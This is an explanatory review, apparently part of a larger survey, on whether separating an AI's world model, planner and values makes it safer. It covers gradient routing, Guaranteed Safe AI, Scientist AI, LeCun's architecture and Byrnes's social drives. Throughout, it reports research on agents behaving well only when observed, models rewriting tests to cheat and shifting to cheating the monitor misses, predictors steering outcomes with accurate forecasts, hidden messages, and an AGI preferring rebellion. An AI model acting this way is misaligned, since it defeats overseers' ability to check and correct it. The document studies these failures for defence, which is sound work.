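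*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes a much stronger claim. Suppose people could read and edit an AGI's world model, but its plans and values stayed opaque. Its author argues that this would be enough to give the AGI the intended goals. People care about abstract things, such as whether somebody is well, while a programmer can easily write a reward only for things that sensors measure. If the programmer could find the right concept in the world model, there would be several ways to connect a goal to it:

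- Train the AGI further until its goals match the concept.
- Throw away everything except the world model and train a new policy on it, so that none of the old goals survive.
- Write a search procedure by hand and run it on the world model.

The concept wouldn't have to be "human values". It could be following instructions as the speaker meant them, or accepting correction.

The essay gives two reasons to think a world model would be easier to read than plans or values. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the most efficient concepts are features of the world itself, so different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. The other is that the planner and many learned habits have to use the world model's concepts, which should make the format of those concepts consistent. An interpreter who worked out the format could read everything stored in it, whereas each habit might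 work in its own way.

This plan works best if the knowledge is all in one place. The essay's example is an AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them. A heated argument may distract the opponent, so the AI does better if it combines what it knows about the game and the argument. But the essay also describes evidence against a single store. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model gave that location when asked about the tower, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. The essay suggests that researchers may not have found the unified model yet, or that it appears only in more capable systems. Han and colleagues' later finding that physical and social reasoning rely on largely different neurons adds to the doubt, although different neurons could still share a format.

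Several readers thought that reading the world model would not be enough. One pointed out that there are many ways to divide up the same world, just as people can be grouped by ethnicity or job. Depending on how it was trained, an AI might have several concepts close to the one people want, or none. Someone looking for a good goal would therefore need to influence how the AI learned its concepts. The essay's author accepted that this might be a problem for "human values" but expected the other targets to be more definite. Another reader noted that the natural abstraction hypothesis helps only if a natural concept exists, the AI has learned it faithfully and people can understand it. "Tree" probably meets these conditions, but it is much less clear that "accepting correction" does.

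Byrnes raised a practical objection to a similar proposal for screening an AI's plans. He imagined a world model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections. A plan would be a list of a few thousand nodes, and an inspector wouldn't know which of them stood for people dying. Byrnes also estimates that a person queries their world model about five times a second and edits it just as often. An AGI working at that speed would make 432,000 queries a day, and an inspector who spent one minute on each would need 300 days without a break. The screening would therefore have to be automatic, and its designers would still have to work out which nodes stood for harm.

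Inspectors also have to choose which situations to test. The person Byrnes was answering suggested running the policy inside the world model, perhaps with tempting traps, and discarding it if it looked suspicious. But if only one situation in a million leads the policy to do serious harm, a test of 10,000 random situations has about a 1 percent chance of including such a situation. Traps improve the odds of catching the kinds of harm that the testers think of.

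A world model written in text, equations and computer code might avoid the labelling problem, and one reader of the essay suggested building an AGI that way around a language model. The essayist doubted that the text would stay readable, because the wording could drift, the system could hide messages in it, and it might grow to terabytes. Querying it would also take an enormous amount of computation, because each step would need a full run of the language model where a much smaller calculation would do.

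### Replacing a part to see what changes

An interpreter can learn what a part contributes by replacing it while leaving the rest unchanged. Cloud and colleagues did this with an agent on a five-by-five grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but they could see which square it reached in only some episodes. The agent had two sub-networks, and a third network blended their outputs. When the researchers saw the agent reach a diamond, they trained only one sub-network on that episode, and when they saw it reach a ghost, they trained only the other.

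The researchers then replaced the blend with the diamond sub-network alone, and the agent headed for diamonds even in episodes that nobody could check. With 5 percent oversight, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. Ordinary training, with a penalty for every ghost the researchers saw, produced an agent that avoided ghosts when it was observed and went to nearby ones when it wasn't.

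The same paper also shows that deleting a part can mislead an interpreter about what the part learned. In a language model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues directed what the model learned from 20 virology-related words into a chosen group of neurons. Deleting the group raised the prediction error by 1.69 on text about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, because the rest of the network had learned to work with those neurons. An interpreter who saw only these results might conclude that the neurons had little to do with virology. Their connection to virology appeared only after the researchers repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text and then let it relearn from two virology examples. Its error was still 0.18 above the original on dangerous biology, but only 0.03 above on ordinary text.

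### Training a network to form modules

Each of these gains depends on having a boundary in a useful place. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, encouraged boundaries to form without choosing them in advance. They gave each neuron a position on an imaginary sheet and added a penalty for long connections:

$$L_{cc}=\lambda\sum_{i,j}\log\left((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|+1\right)$$

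Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is its length. The constant $d_s$ adjusts how much length matters compared with strength, and $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty. During training, the researchers also swapped neurons' positions when this reduced the penalty. They then deleted weak connections and used an algorithm to look for groups of neurons with strong internal connections and similar activity.

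The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and learned to move around small grids to reach a goal or a key. The groups handled different directions of movement. Disabling one group cut forward and backward moves by 83 percent in a three-dimensional task, and disabling another cut up and down moves by 95 percent in the key task. Forming these groups lowered the networks' success by 0.8 percent in the key task and by 11.4 and 12.5 percent in two tasks with moving obstacles. Training took 17 percent longer on average.

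The method also exposed a flaw in an agent that played Pong. Its network formed only one module, but that module was strongly connected to the input for the opponent's position. The opponent always followed the ball, so the agent had learned to rely on the opponent's position and could fail against one that moved differently. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the agent with only a small loss in performance.

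*Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) describes an agent with modules chosen in advance, each designed to answer one type of question. The agent was a small image-processing network that moved around grids of up to 32 by 32 squares. One module predicted which squares the agent could reach, one found paths, one compared goals and one chose actions. The modules increased the number of parameters by about 40 percent.

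| Training | Overlap between predicted and truly reachable squares | Average error in path length | Return from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 0.72 | 8.4 | 0.89 |
| Questions only | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 2.1 | 0.82 |

When trained on questions alone, the agent identified almost exactly where it could go but was bad at getting there. An accurate answer from one module is therefore weak evidence about what the action module will do. For example, an inspector who asks whether a robot can reach a locked room may get a correct answer and still not know whether the robot will try.

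### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

The California and diamond experiments both used gradient routing, in which people decide which part of a network learns from which data. In its simplest form, each example $z$ changes the parameters $\theta_j$ of part $j$ by

$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j-\eta\,m_j(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial\theta_j}$$

$L$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $m_j(z)$ is 1 if part $j$ may learn from example $z$ and 0 otherwise. The whole network can still help produce the answer. After training, developers can delete the part that holds the unwanted content.

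Later projects applied the idea to larger models and harder material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) confined knowledge of biology to a few neurons and one attention head in each layer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) gave one model four removable modules, each for a different subject. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) used routing to confine cheating.

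| Experiment | What they removed | Parameters | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Stories that mention trees or forests | 28 million | Better removal than leaving out the labelled stories, when some labels were missing | Worse predictions on other stories |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, from a model trained on Wikipedia | 254 million | Took 350 steps of retraining to recover, against 50 for a method applied after training | 5 to 6 percent more computation for the same general performance |
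| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the Lisp programming language | 800 million, with further tests from 50 million to 5 billion | Close to separate models trained without the data | At most 10 percent more active parameters in the affected layers |
| Ward and colleagues | Cheating on a number puzzle | 8 billion | Almost no cheating | Extra neurons and a second training task, with no loss of skill compared with the best alternatives |

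The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove the relevant data before training, but people never label all of it. Gradient routing is less affected by missing labels because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once training on labelled examples has built useful features in the chosen part of the network, those features also respond to similar unlabelled examples. They reduce the error on those examples, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

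Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish data had no label, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the Spanish part, the rest of the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

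Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage when they labelled only half their data. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict equally well. On the removed subjects, their method scored 0.60 and filtering the data scored 0.85. A score of 0.60 is far from total ignorance, partly because predicting a virology paper also takes general knowledge of English. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

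Ward and colleagues used routing on cheating that a monitor could only partly detect. In their puzzle, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned both its solution and the program that tested the solution, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. The monitor caught models that replaced the test with one that always passed, but not models that deleted the rule against using a number twice. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to deleting the rule in about 26 percent of its attempts.

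With routing, flagged attempts still earned their full reward, so the model gained nothing by hiding its cheating from the monitor. The researchers gave the model two sets of new neurons and let flagged attempts change only one set, which they later deleted. Before the deletion, the model cheated by replacing the test in up to 38 percent of attempts. Afterwards, it hardly cheated in any way. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before this training. Ward and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate coding work that included cheating.

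An interpreter can use these methods to locate some content, but not to translate it. Roland and colleagues control which data updates a module, but the module can represent that data in any way. The experiments separated subjects and behaviours, so they don't show that routing could separate a world model from a planner.

### When a part does more than its name suggests

Absorption can also make a part's name too narrow. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to their chosen number, but after training the words most closely associated with it also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida". Someone who read activity there as meaning "California" would often be wrong. This breadth helps developers remove content, because deleting a part also deletes the related material it has absorbed, but it makes the part's name a less reliable guide to what its activity means.

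A world model could also contain a planner. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* raises this possibility for systems trained to answer questions about the world. Such a system has to simulate the world, find the relevant facts in the simulation and put them into a form that people understand. The last two steps may need a general ability to search for ways of reaching a goal. Developers couldn't simply penalise every planning process they found in the model, because an accurate world model has to represent how people plan in order to predict what they do.

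*Research Agenda*, a later proposal to build a world model with no agent attached, expresses cautious optimism that such a model could be inert, but warns that anything strongly optimised is dangerous, whether or not it resembles an agent. If a planner had formed inside an AGI's world model, an interpreter who discarded the policy and kept the world model would keep that planner too. Testing a plan in the world model could then activate the hidden planner.

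## Safety designs that rely on separate parts

A planner hidden inside a world model would be most dangerous in a system that uses the world model as a safety device. Several proposals for safe AI use a world model this way or depend on some other boundary between parts. The proposals differ in how much learned content people would have to read and how much they would have to trust without reading.

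### A proof about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that put three parts around an AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI, or a single output, meets the specification, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

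One example is an AI that designs DNA sequences for a laboratory machine to make. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification rules out sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen. The machine makes a sequence only if the verifier shows that the risk is below a set limit. The AI can be a single black box because the check doesn't depend on how the AI was built or whether anyone can interpret it.

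The verifier proves only that the output will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. So the design relies on the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, preferably by overestimating the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Trained black-box simulators are near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited are higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics are higher still. They think a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

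The main objection is that a verifier can reason correctly from a description of the real world, such as a description of human cells, but can't prove that the description is true. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about cells that you have to observe. They also mention that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

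One of their replies is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the verifier has proved that a policy is safe for $n$ steps, and the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. Then

$$P(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps})\ge(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the policy has at least a 90 percent chance of staying safe for 100 steps, but the guarantee falls to 37 percent for 1,000 steps. This favours short deployments with a new check after each one, which the paper also recommends. But someone has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from tests or judgment, and an estimate based on ordinary actions could be much too low for an AI that searches hard for actions that pass the check. Some of the actions it finds will pass only because the model is wrong about them.

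They also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI able to carry out a complicated takeover plan would need to predict the world well. This shows that such a model could exist, perhaps inside the dangerous AI, but not that people could build one they can audit. Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a separate world model at least lets outsiders see and dispute those assumptions.

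People are especially hard to model, so the paper suggests listing a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the verifier to prove safety for every one. A broader set gives a stronger guarantee but allows fewer useful actions. The specification is also difficult to write for a general assistant, since nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice. Specifications are easier to write for narrow jobs, such as translating a program from one programming language to another, where the new program has to do the same thing as the old one.

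*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and describes them as challenging to construct. Researchers can prove more limited things about learned models. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) restricts the weights of the dynamics network during training so that, for the same action, one step can increase the distance between two hidden states by at most a factor of $c$. With $c=1.05$, the distance can grow at most 2.7-fold in 20 steps. This bound holds whatever the network has learned, so nobody has to interpret the network. But it limits only how quickly the model's predictions can diverge from each other, and they could still all be wrong about the world.

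### A predictor with no goal

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that understands the world without trying to change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design Scientist AI and divides it into two learned parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine estimates the probability that a possible answer $Y$ to a question $X$ is true. Neither part has a goal, and the system keeps no memory between questions.

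The ideal answer averages over all the theories $T$, weighted by how well the data $D$ support them:

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(Y\mid X,T)\,P(T\mid D)$$

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one gives a new drug a 40 percent chance of harming patients and the other gives it no chance. Averaging them gives a 20 percent risk, but ordinary training could settle on the second theory and produce a model that estimates no risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that a planner using an overconfident model can find "false treasures", plans that work only in the model.

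People should be able to read the theories, because the world model would express them as statements about causes and effects. Much of the inference machine would stay opaque. The paper compares the two parts to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large neural network. People would trust the inference machine because each properly posed question has a single correct probability, and more computation should bring the machine closer to it. An agent's developers could use the machine as a guardrail. Ordinary code would query it for the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

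The two parts are not fully separate. Weighing a theory in the world model requires an estimate of how well the theory explains the data, and Bengio and colleagues expect to use the inference machine to make this estimate. An error in the opaque inference machine could therefore change how much weight the readable world model gives each theory.

Even a system that only answers questions can influence the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a number goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of a rise equals the probability the system has just published for it, as long as that probability is between one quarter and three quarters, so every forecast in this range is correct. A system with a hidden preference for the number 10 could forecast three quarters whenever the number was below 10 and one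 quarter whenever it was above. It would steer the number towards 10 while making only accurate forecasts.

The 2026 design has a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and an Explainer, which writes intermediate statements for the Predictor to assess. Any pursuit of goals happens in separate code that people can audit. Training uses a fixed set of data and never favours a Predictor because of what its forecasts would bring about. The data also distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor can learn from people's claims without imitating the people who made them.

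The formal requirement is that training must treat futures that are equally likely beforehand in the same way, which is a kind of symmetry. In the example, a Predictor with this symmetry could still steer the number towards 0, but not towards 10, because any pull towards 10 would come with an equal pull towards −10. Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process rather than to every Predictor, because a partly trained one will almost certainly break it.

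Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even behind the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the highest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible Predictors are grouped by training error, before training has favoured any of them. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply this fraction by. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces one is at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, because the paper doesn't measure either quantity.

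The argument depends mostly on $C_{\text{bad}}$ being small, which Bengio and colleagues assume in the theorem and give reasons to believe. To cause a large disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that. The most serious objection is that training might favour a hidden optimiser, of the kind Hubinger and colleagues warned about, because it predicts well. Bengio and colleagues reply that the optimiser would either appear in the Explainer's statements or make forecasting errors that training penalises. They admit that beliefs the system can't put into words might never appear in the statements. The penalty also works only if training covers the questions that matter, since a Predictor could be accurate on every question it was trained on and wrong about a few crucial plans.

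The theorem concerns the Predictor's hidden goals. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. It also measures safety by what the data support, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest Predictor will give the hazard a low probability. Guaranteed safe AI has much the same gap, but there it comes from the world model instead of the data.

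The 2026 paper lists requirements for preparing the data but gives no finished algorithm. In September, LawZero (2026), Bengio's non-profit organisation, announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for the work. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends using Scientist AI as one component in a system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

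### A fixed cost and a learned critic

In 2022, the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed an architecture for autonomous AI that pursues goals. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) lists its six modules as perception, a world model, a cost module, short-term memory, an actor and a configurator. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), perception estimates the current state of the world, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module scores them. The system then takes the actions with the lowest expected cost.

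The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed and represents basic needs such as avoiding pain and hunger. The critic is learned and predicts future intrinsic cost from remembered episodes. For example, if a household robot has an intrinsic cost for bumping into people, its critic might learn to predict a high cost in crowded kitchens. In Byrnes's terms, the intrinsic cost is a reward function with the sign reversed, and the critic is a value function.

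Hard-wiring the intrinsic cost means that learning can't rewrite the system's basic drives. But the system is safe only if someone can write an intrinsic cost that leads to safe behaviour, and Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to do that. In the failure he considers most likely, the world model, critic and planner all work properly, and the system carries out a plan to kill people. He said he could rename the reward function "function #5829" and still explain step by step why this would happen.

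Byrnes still values the separate modules, because knowing which module is which gives developers more ways to intervene. A commenter who discussed the critique with him thought the modules' labels were misleading, because the actor and the critic would probably each develop a specialised world model and some ability to plan, and the actor's values could differ from the critic's. Values and planning could also leak into the world model unless developers prevented it. Byrnes replied that a complete planning agent was unlikely to be hidden inside the world model, and that developers could guard against it. The commenter agreed that choosing the right reward should come first, but pointed out two failures that could happen without a hidden agent. The critic might never learn to predict costs correctly, or the actor might learn to do something other than minimise the critic's estimates.

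The Sokoban network partly supports the commenter's view, since the same channels and connections handled its plans, values and knowledge of how boxes move. But it was a single network trained on one reward, whereas LeCun's world model would learn mainly by predicting observations, so it would be less likely to absorb values.

The configurator is another weak point. It prepares all the other modules for the current task, and a review cited in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* calls it underspecified. If it can change the weight of each part of the intrinsic cost, it could effectively switch off a drive without anyone editing the drive itself.

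Most of the recent work in LeCun's line is about the world model, which predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every pixel. Better predictions don't help anyone decide what to write in the intrinsic cost. These models can collapse, giving every input nearly the same description, which makes prediction trivial and useless. *LeWorldModel* (2026) avoids this with a fairly simple training objective and only 15 million parameters, and it plans up to 48 times faster than approaches that use large pretrained models. *LeWAM* (2026) extends end-to-end training to actions as well as predictions, and its ethics statement requires independent safety mechanisms for any physical deployment.

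### Social drives for a brain-like AGI

Byrnes has been trying to work out what reward function to write for a brain-like AGI. His 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls the reward function "by far our most important intervention point" for such a system. The reward code is separate from everything the AGI learns, but Byrnes does not guarantee that the AGI would be safe. Human drives sometimes lead to compassion and honesty, and he hopes similar drives could do the same in an AGI.

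Byrnes would start with two drives. Sympathy Reward is positive when the AGI thinks someone it regards as a friend feels pleasure, and negative when it thinks the friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way, but only when the friend is thinking about the AGI. He would leave out the human drives to enjoy an enemy's pain and to pick fights. Sympathy Reward alone might produce an AGI that straps everyone to tables and drugs them into bliss. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the AGI take pride in following norms and respecting what people want.

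To calculate either drive, the reward code needs information about what the AGI thinks a person is feeling. That information is in the learned world model, which has no labels. Byrnes leans towards having the AGI watch many videos of people, so that it forms its own concepts of emotions, and then having programmers find and label those concepts. The plan therefore works only if interpretability succeeds on a few important concepts and the labels stay correct while the AGI keeps learning.

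Byrnes describes a dilemma about those labels. Suppose a signal based on people's faces teaches the AGI what counts as a pleased person. If the signal keeps updating the AGI, someone may eventually invent lifelike artificial faces, and the AGI could get rewarded for making them smile. If the updates stop, the AGI's idea of a person may change until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable but leans towards continuing the updates, because human values already develop this way.

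The most worrying objection is that the desire for approval may restrain people only because other people can catch them. Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught. A superintelligent AGI could find lies that nobody would catch. He counters that people also care about being honest even when the listener wouldn't mind a lie, and that some want to live up to the standards of a cartoon character, who can't approve of anything. He concludes that this kind of pride could persist in an AGI far more powerful than people, but only if the AGI acquires it in the right way.

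An AGI that only wants a person's approval will probably learn to *seem* honest, because that is what affects the person's immediate reaction. Byrnes would rather start by giving the AGI a strong dislike of being confused. An AGI with this drive might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. He doesn't fully understand how this happens in people.

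A commenter proposed making the AGI risk-averse instead, so that it would prefer a small, reliable payment to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes answered with an example in which the AGI's makers need advice on stopping a rival company's dangerous AI. A rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, and honest advice works only if people believe it and act on it. Failure is equally bad for the AGI in both cases, but a successful rebellion is better for it than successful advice. So unless the advice has more than a 50 percent chance of working, the AGI will prefer to rebel, however much it dislikes risk. The commenter thought the advice would have a much higher chance of working.

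Byrnes's favourite version of the plan is to build an AGI that wants to understand the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it finds. He writes that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives look worse. He next wants to study why people's personalities differ, hoping to learn which changes to innate drives produce which adult motives.

### If one score trained every part

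The four designs depend on separate training in different ways.

| Design | Learned content people need to read | Learned content people need to trust | Effect of training every learned part on one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | The world model, in the stronger versions | Any unreadable parts of the world model or specification | The guarantee fails if the score can change the world model |
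| Scientist AI | Theories and written explanations | The estimated probabilities | The safety argument fails if the score depends on what the forecasts bring about |
| LeCun's architecture | None is required | The world model, critic and actor | The intrinsic cost stays fixed, but the other labels become less reliable |
| Social drives | Concepts of people and their feelings | The values that develop from the drives | The drives fail if reward can change those concepts |

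In guaranteed safe AI, developers can train the AI that proposes actions end to end, but training the world model with it is dangerous. If one score rewards useful actions that pass the verifier, training can raise that score by making the AI safer or by making the world model predict less harm. In the second case, the proofs would still be valid, but dangerous actions would pass the verifier because the world model underestimates their harm.

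Scientist AI is the most vulnerable, because its safety argument depends directly on what training rewards. If developers trained the whole system on users' ratings of its advice, it could learn to give forecasts that produced high ratings. Training everything on prediction errors is less clearly a problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to keep beliefs about the past separate from forecasts:

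$$J(Q)=J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};D)+J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}};\operatorname{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big)$$

$Q_{\text{past}}$ is the Predictor's explanation of the data, and $Q_{\text{future}}$ is its forecasts. The operation $\operatorname{sg}$, called a stop-gradient, lets the forecasts use the explanation but prevents errors in the forecasts from changing it. The researchers haven't yet worked out whether this is enough to meet their symmetry requirement.

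LeCun's architecture can tolerate some joint training. *LeWorldModel* trains the network that processes pixels together with the network that makes predictions, and a cost module could still be separate from both. But if developers trained the world model to lower the *predicted* cost, it could learn to predict low-cost outcomes whatever the actor did. The hard-wired intrinsic cost would be unchanged, but it would be scoring false predictions.

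Byrnes's social drives have a similar weakness, because the reward code would rely on a learned concept such as "this person is pleased". If reward could also change the concept, training might lead the AGI to classify people as pleased when they aren't. Developers could avoid this by training the world model only on its prediction errors.

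## How failures differ between joined and separate systems

Training a world model only on its prediction errors stops reward from distorting it, but a system with separate parts can still fail in other ways. Some of these failures also occur in a single black box, sometimes in a different place, while others arise only because the system has separate parts.

### Goals that nobody chose

The biggest worry with a single black box is a hidden optimiser with a goal its makers can't name or find. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), Byrnes rules this case out by assuming that people will know the learning algorithm, which he says generally makes safety problems much easier. As far as he knows, a search over learning algorithms might instead turn up an AI that has some pointless goal and poses as a learning algorithm.

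Byrnes distinguishes an ordinary failure from an exotic one in a system with separate parts. In the ordinary failure, which he fears in LeCun's design, every part works and the system still carries out a plan to kill people. This happens because something in the world model has a high value that it shouldn't have. It is hard to prevent, partly because an AGI has to judge plans unlike anything it has experienced.

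Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that such a misjudgment gets corrected soon after the AGI acts on it, as long as the reward function stays on and its code is right. He sees two exceptions. Some actions are irreversible, such as building another AGI or permanently editing the reward function, so the correction comes too late. An agent can also avoid the experience that would change its values, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug.

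The exotic failure is the agent hidden inside the world model, which Byrnes thinks developers can guard against. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), he gives three precautions for a part that only predicts:

- Train it on things that have already happened. The next word of an old document is already fixed, so the model can't improve its score by influencing the world. A forecast about tomorrow could make itself come true.
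- Train it by backpropagation, not by trial and error. Suppose the model stumbles on a way to corrupt the computer memory that holds the right answers. Trial and error would reinforce the trick because it works. Backpropagation follows only the program's intended operations, so it would be as likely to drop the trick as to keep it.
- Don't secretly act on its beliefs. Suppose people buy a stock whenever the model expects the price to rise, and their buying pushes the price up. The model's forecasts of a rise come true and its forecasts of a fall often don't, so it gradually stops predicting falls. Telling the model about the purchases lets it learn what really happened.

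Developers can't apply these precautions to a single black box in the same way, because they don't know of any part that only predicts. Even with separate parts, the precautions don't prove that the world model is harmless. Byrnes writes that he doesn't yet have a full argument for this, and that a 200-layer neural network is harder to vouch for than an explicit network of probabilities, since nobody knows what layer 100 is calculating. A commenter on the post argues that gradient descent is unlikely to create a deceptive optimiser, but calls this a hunch. Byrnes thinks even a complete proof that the world model was harmless would be a tiny step towards showing that the whole AGI was safe, because the ordinary failure would remain.

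In the 2021 evolution essay, Byrnes took no side on which arrangement is safer. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says one gap between the designers and the AGI's desires is "probably better" than two, as there were with evolution.

### Plans that win because the model is wrong

A planner can cause trouble even if its world model has no hidden goals and no consistent bias. Suppose the planner scores $n$ plans that are all equally good. Each score is off by a random error $e_i$, with an average of zero and a standard error of 1. The planner picks the highest score, so it picks the plan with the luckiest error. The best-looking of 10 plans looks better than it is by about 1.5 on average. With 1,000 plans the excess is about 3.2, and with a million it is about 4.9. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$,

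$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i\le n} e_i\right]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

The excess grows slowly with every extra plan. Testing the world model on random plans would reveal no bias, because the bias appears only in the plan that is chosen.

Searching can still be worthwhile. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans will score about 4.6 above average, and its true value will be about 2.3 above average, which is worse than its score suggests but still good.

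Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in a thousand is a disaster that the world model scores above every good plan. A planner that considers 10 plans has about a 1 percent chance of choosing a disaster. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63 percent, and with a million a disaster is practically certain, so searching more plans makes the system worse. This may partly explain why MuZero's scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell when Guei and colleagues let it run thousands of simulations per move.

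Training can exploit errors in the same way. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this with a large reward model standing in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept going up, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the language model simply wrote $n$ answers and kept the best-scoring one, the large model's score followed

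$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $R$ is the true gain, $d$ measures how far the selection has moved from the model's original behaviour, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Bigger reward models and more training data helped, but the gain still rose and then fell.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve this. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. These models also got better and then worse as training moved them further from their starting point, sometimes before they had completed one pass through the training data. Even without a reward model, training could still push a model toward bad answers that the comparisons didn't cover.

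Byrnes and language-model researchers disagree about how bad the result of training against a flawed reward would be. In *Foom & Doom 2*, an imagined critic points out that a language model trained too hard against a reward model just prints "bean bean bean". Byrnes answers that this happens because such training makes language models less capable. He argues that a brain-like AGI would get its abilities from reinforcement learning, so training it hard against a flawed reward could produce a very capable agent with a strange goal.

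Separation mostly changes when this failure happens. A joined policy absorbs the world model's errors during training, while a separate planner can exploit them every time it makes a decision. But with a separate planner, developers can limit the number of plans it considers, or rescore the winning plan with a second world model. The second score is unbiased if the two models' errors are independent, because the second model played no part in choosing the plan. Models trained on the same data will probably share some errors, though. And if the planner keeps submitting plans until one passes, the second model becomes part of the search, and the planner will find that model's errors too.

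### A slot that accepts any goal

Developers can choose a system's innate drives if its design has an explicit slot for a reward function. Byrnes thinks this design also makes the system more dangerous than a language model, which acquires its values together with its knowledge.

Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. It starts from the fact that nothing founds a successful company by acting at random, so something must explain how an AI finds the right actions. Byrnes knows of only two explanations that work in practice. The AI might want certain results and search for ways to get them, or it might imitate people who know what to do.

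Pretraining gives a language model human habits, because learning that people tend to write a certain thing in a certain context directly makes the model more likely to write it too. An agent with a separate reward function can learn what people do without becoming more likely to do it. If it sees a man waiting in line for ice cream, it learns that he wants ice cream and that waiting gets him some, but it has no reason to join the line, or to care whether he gets any, unless its own rewards give it one.

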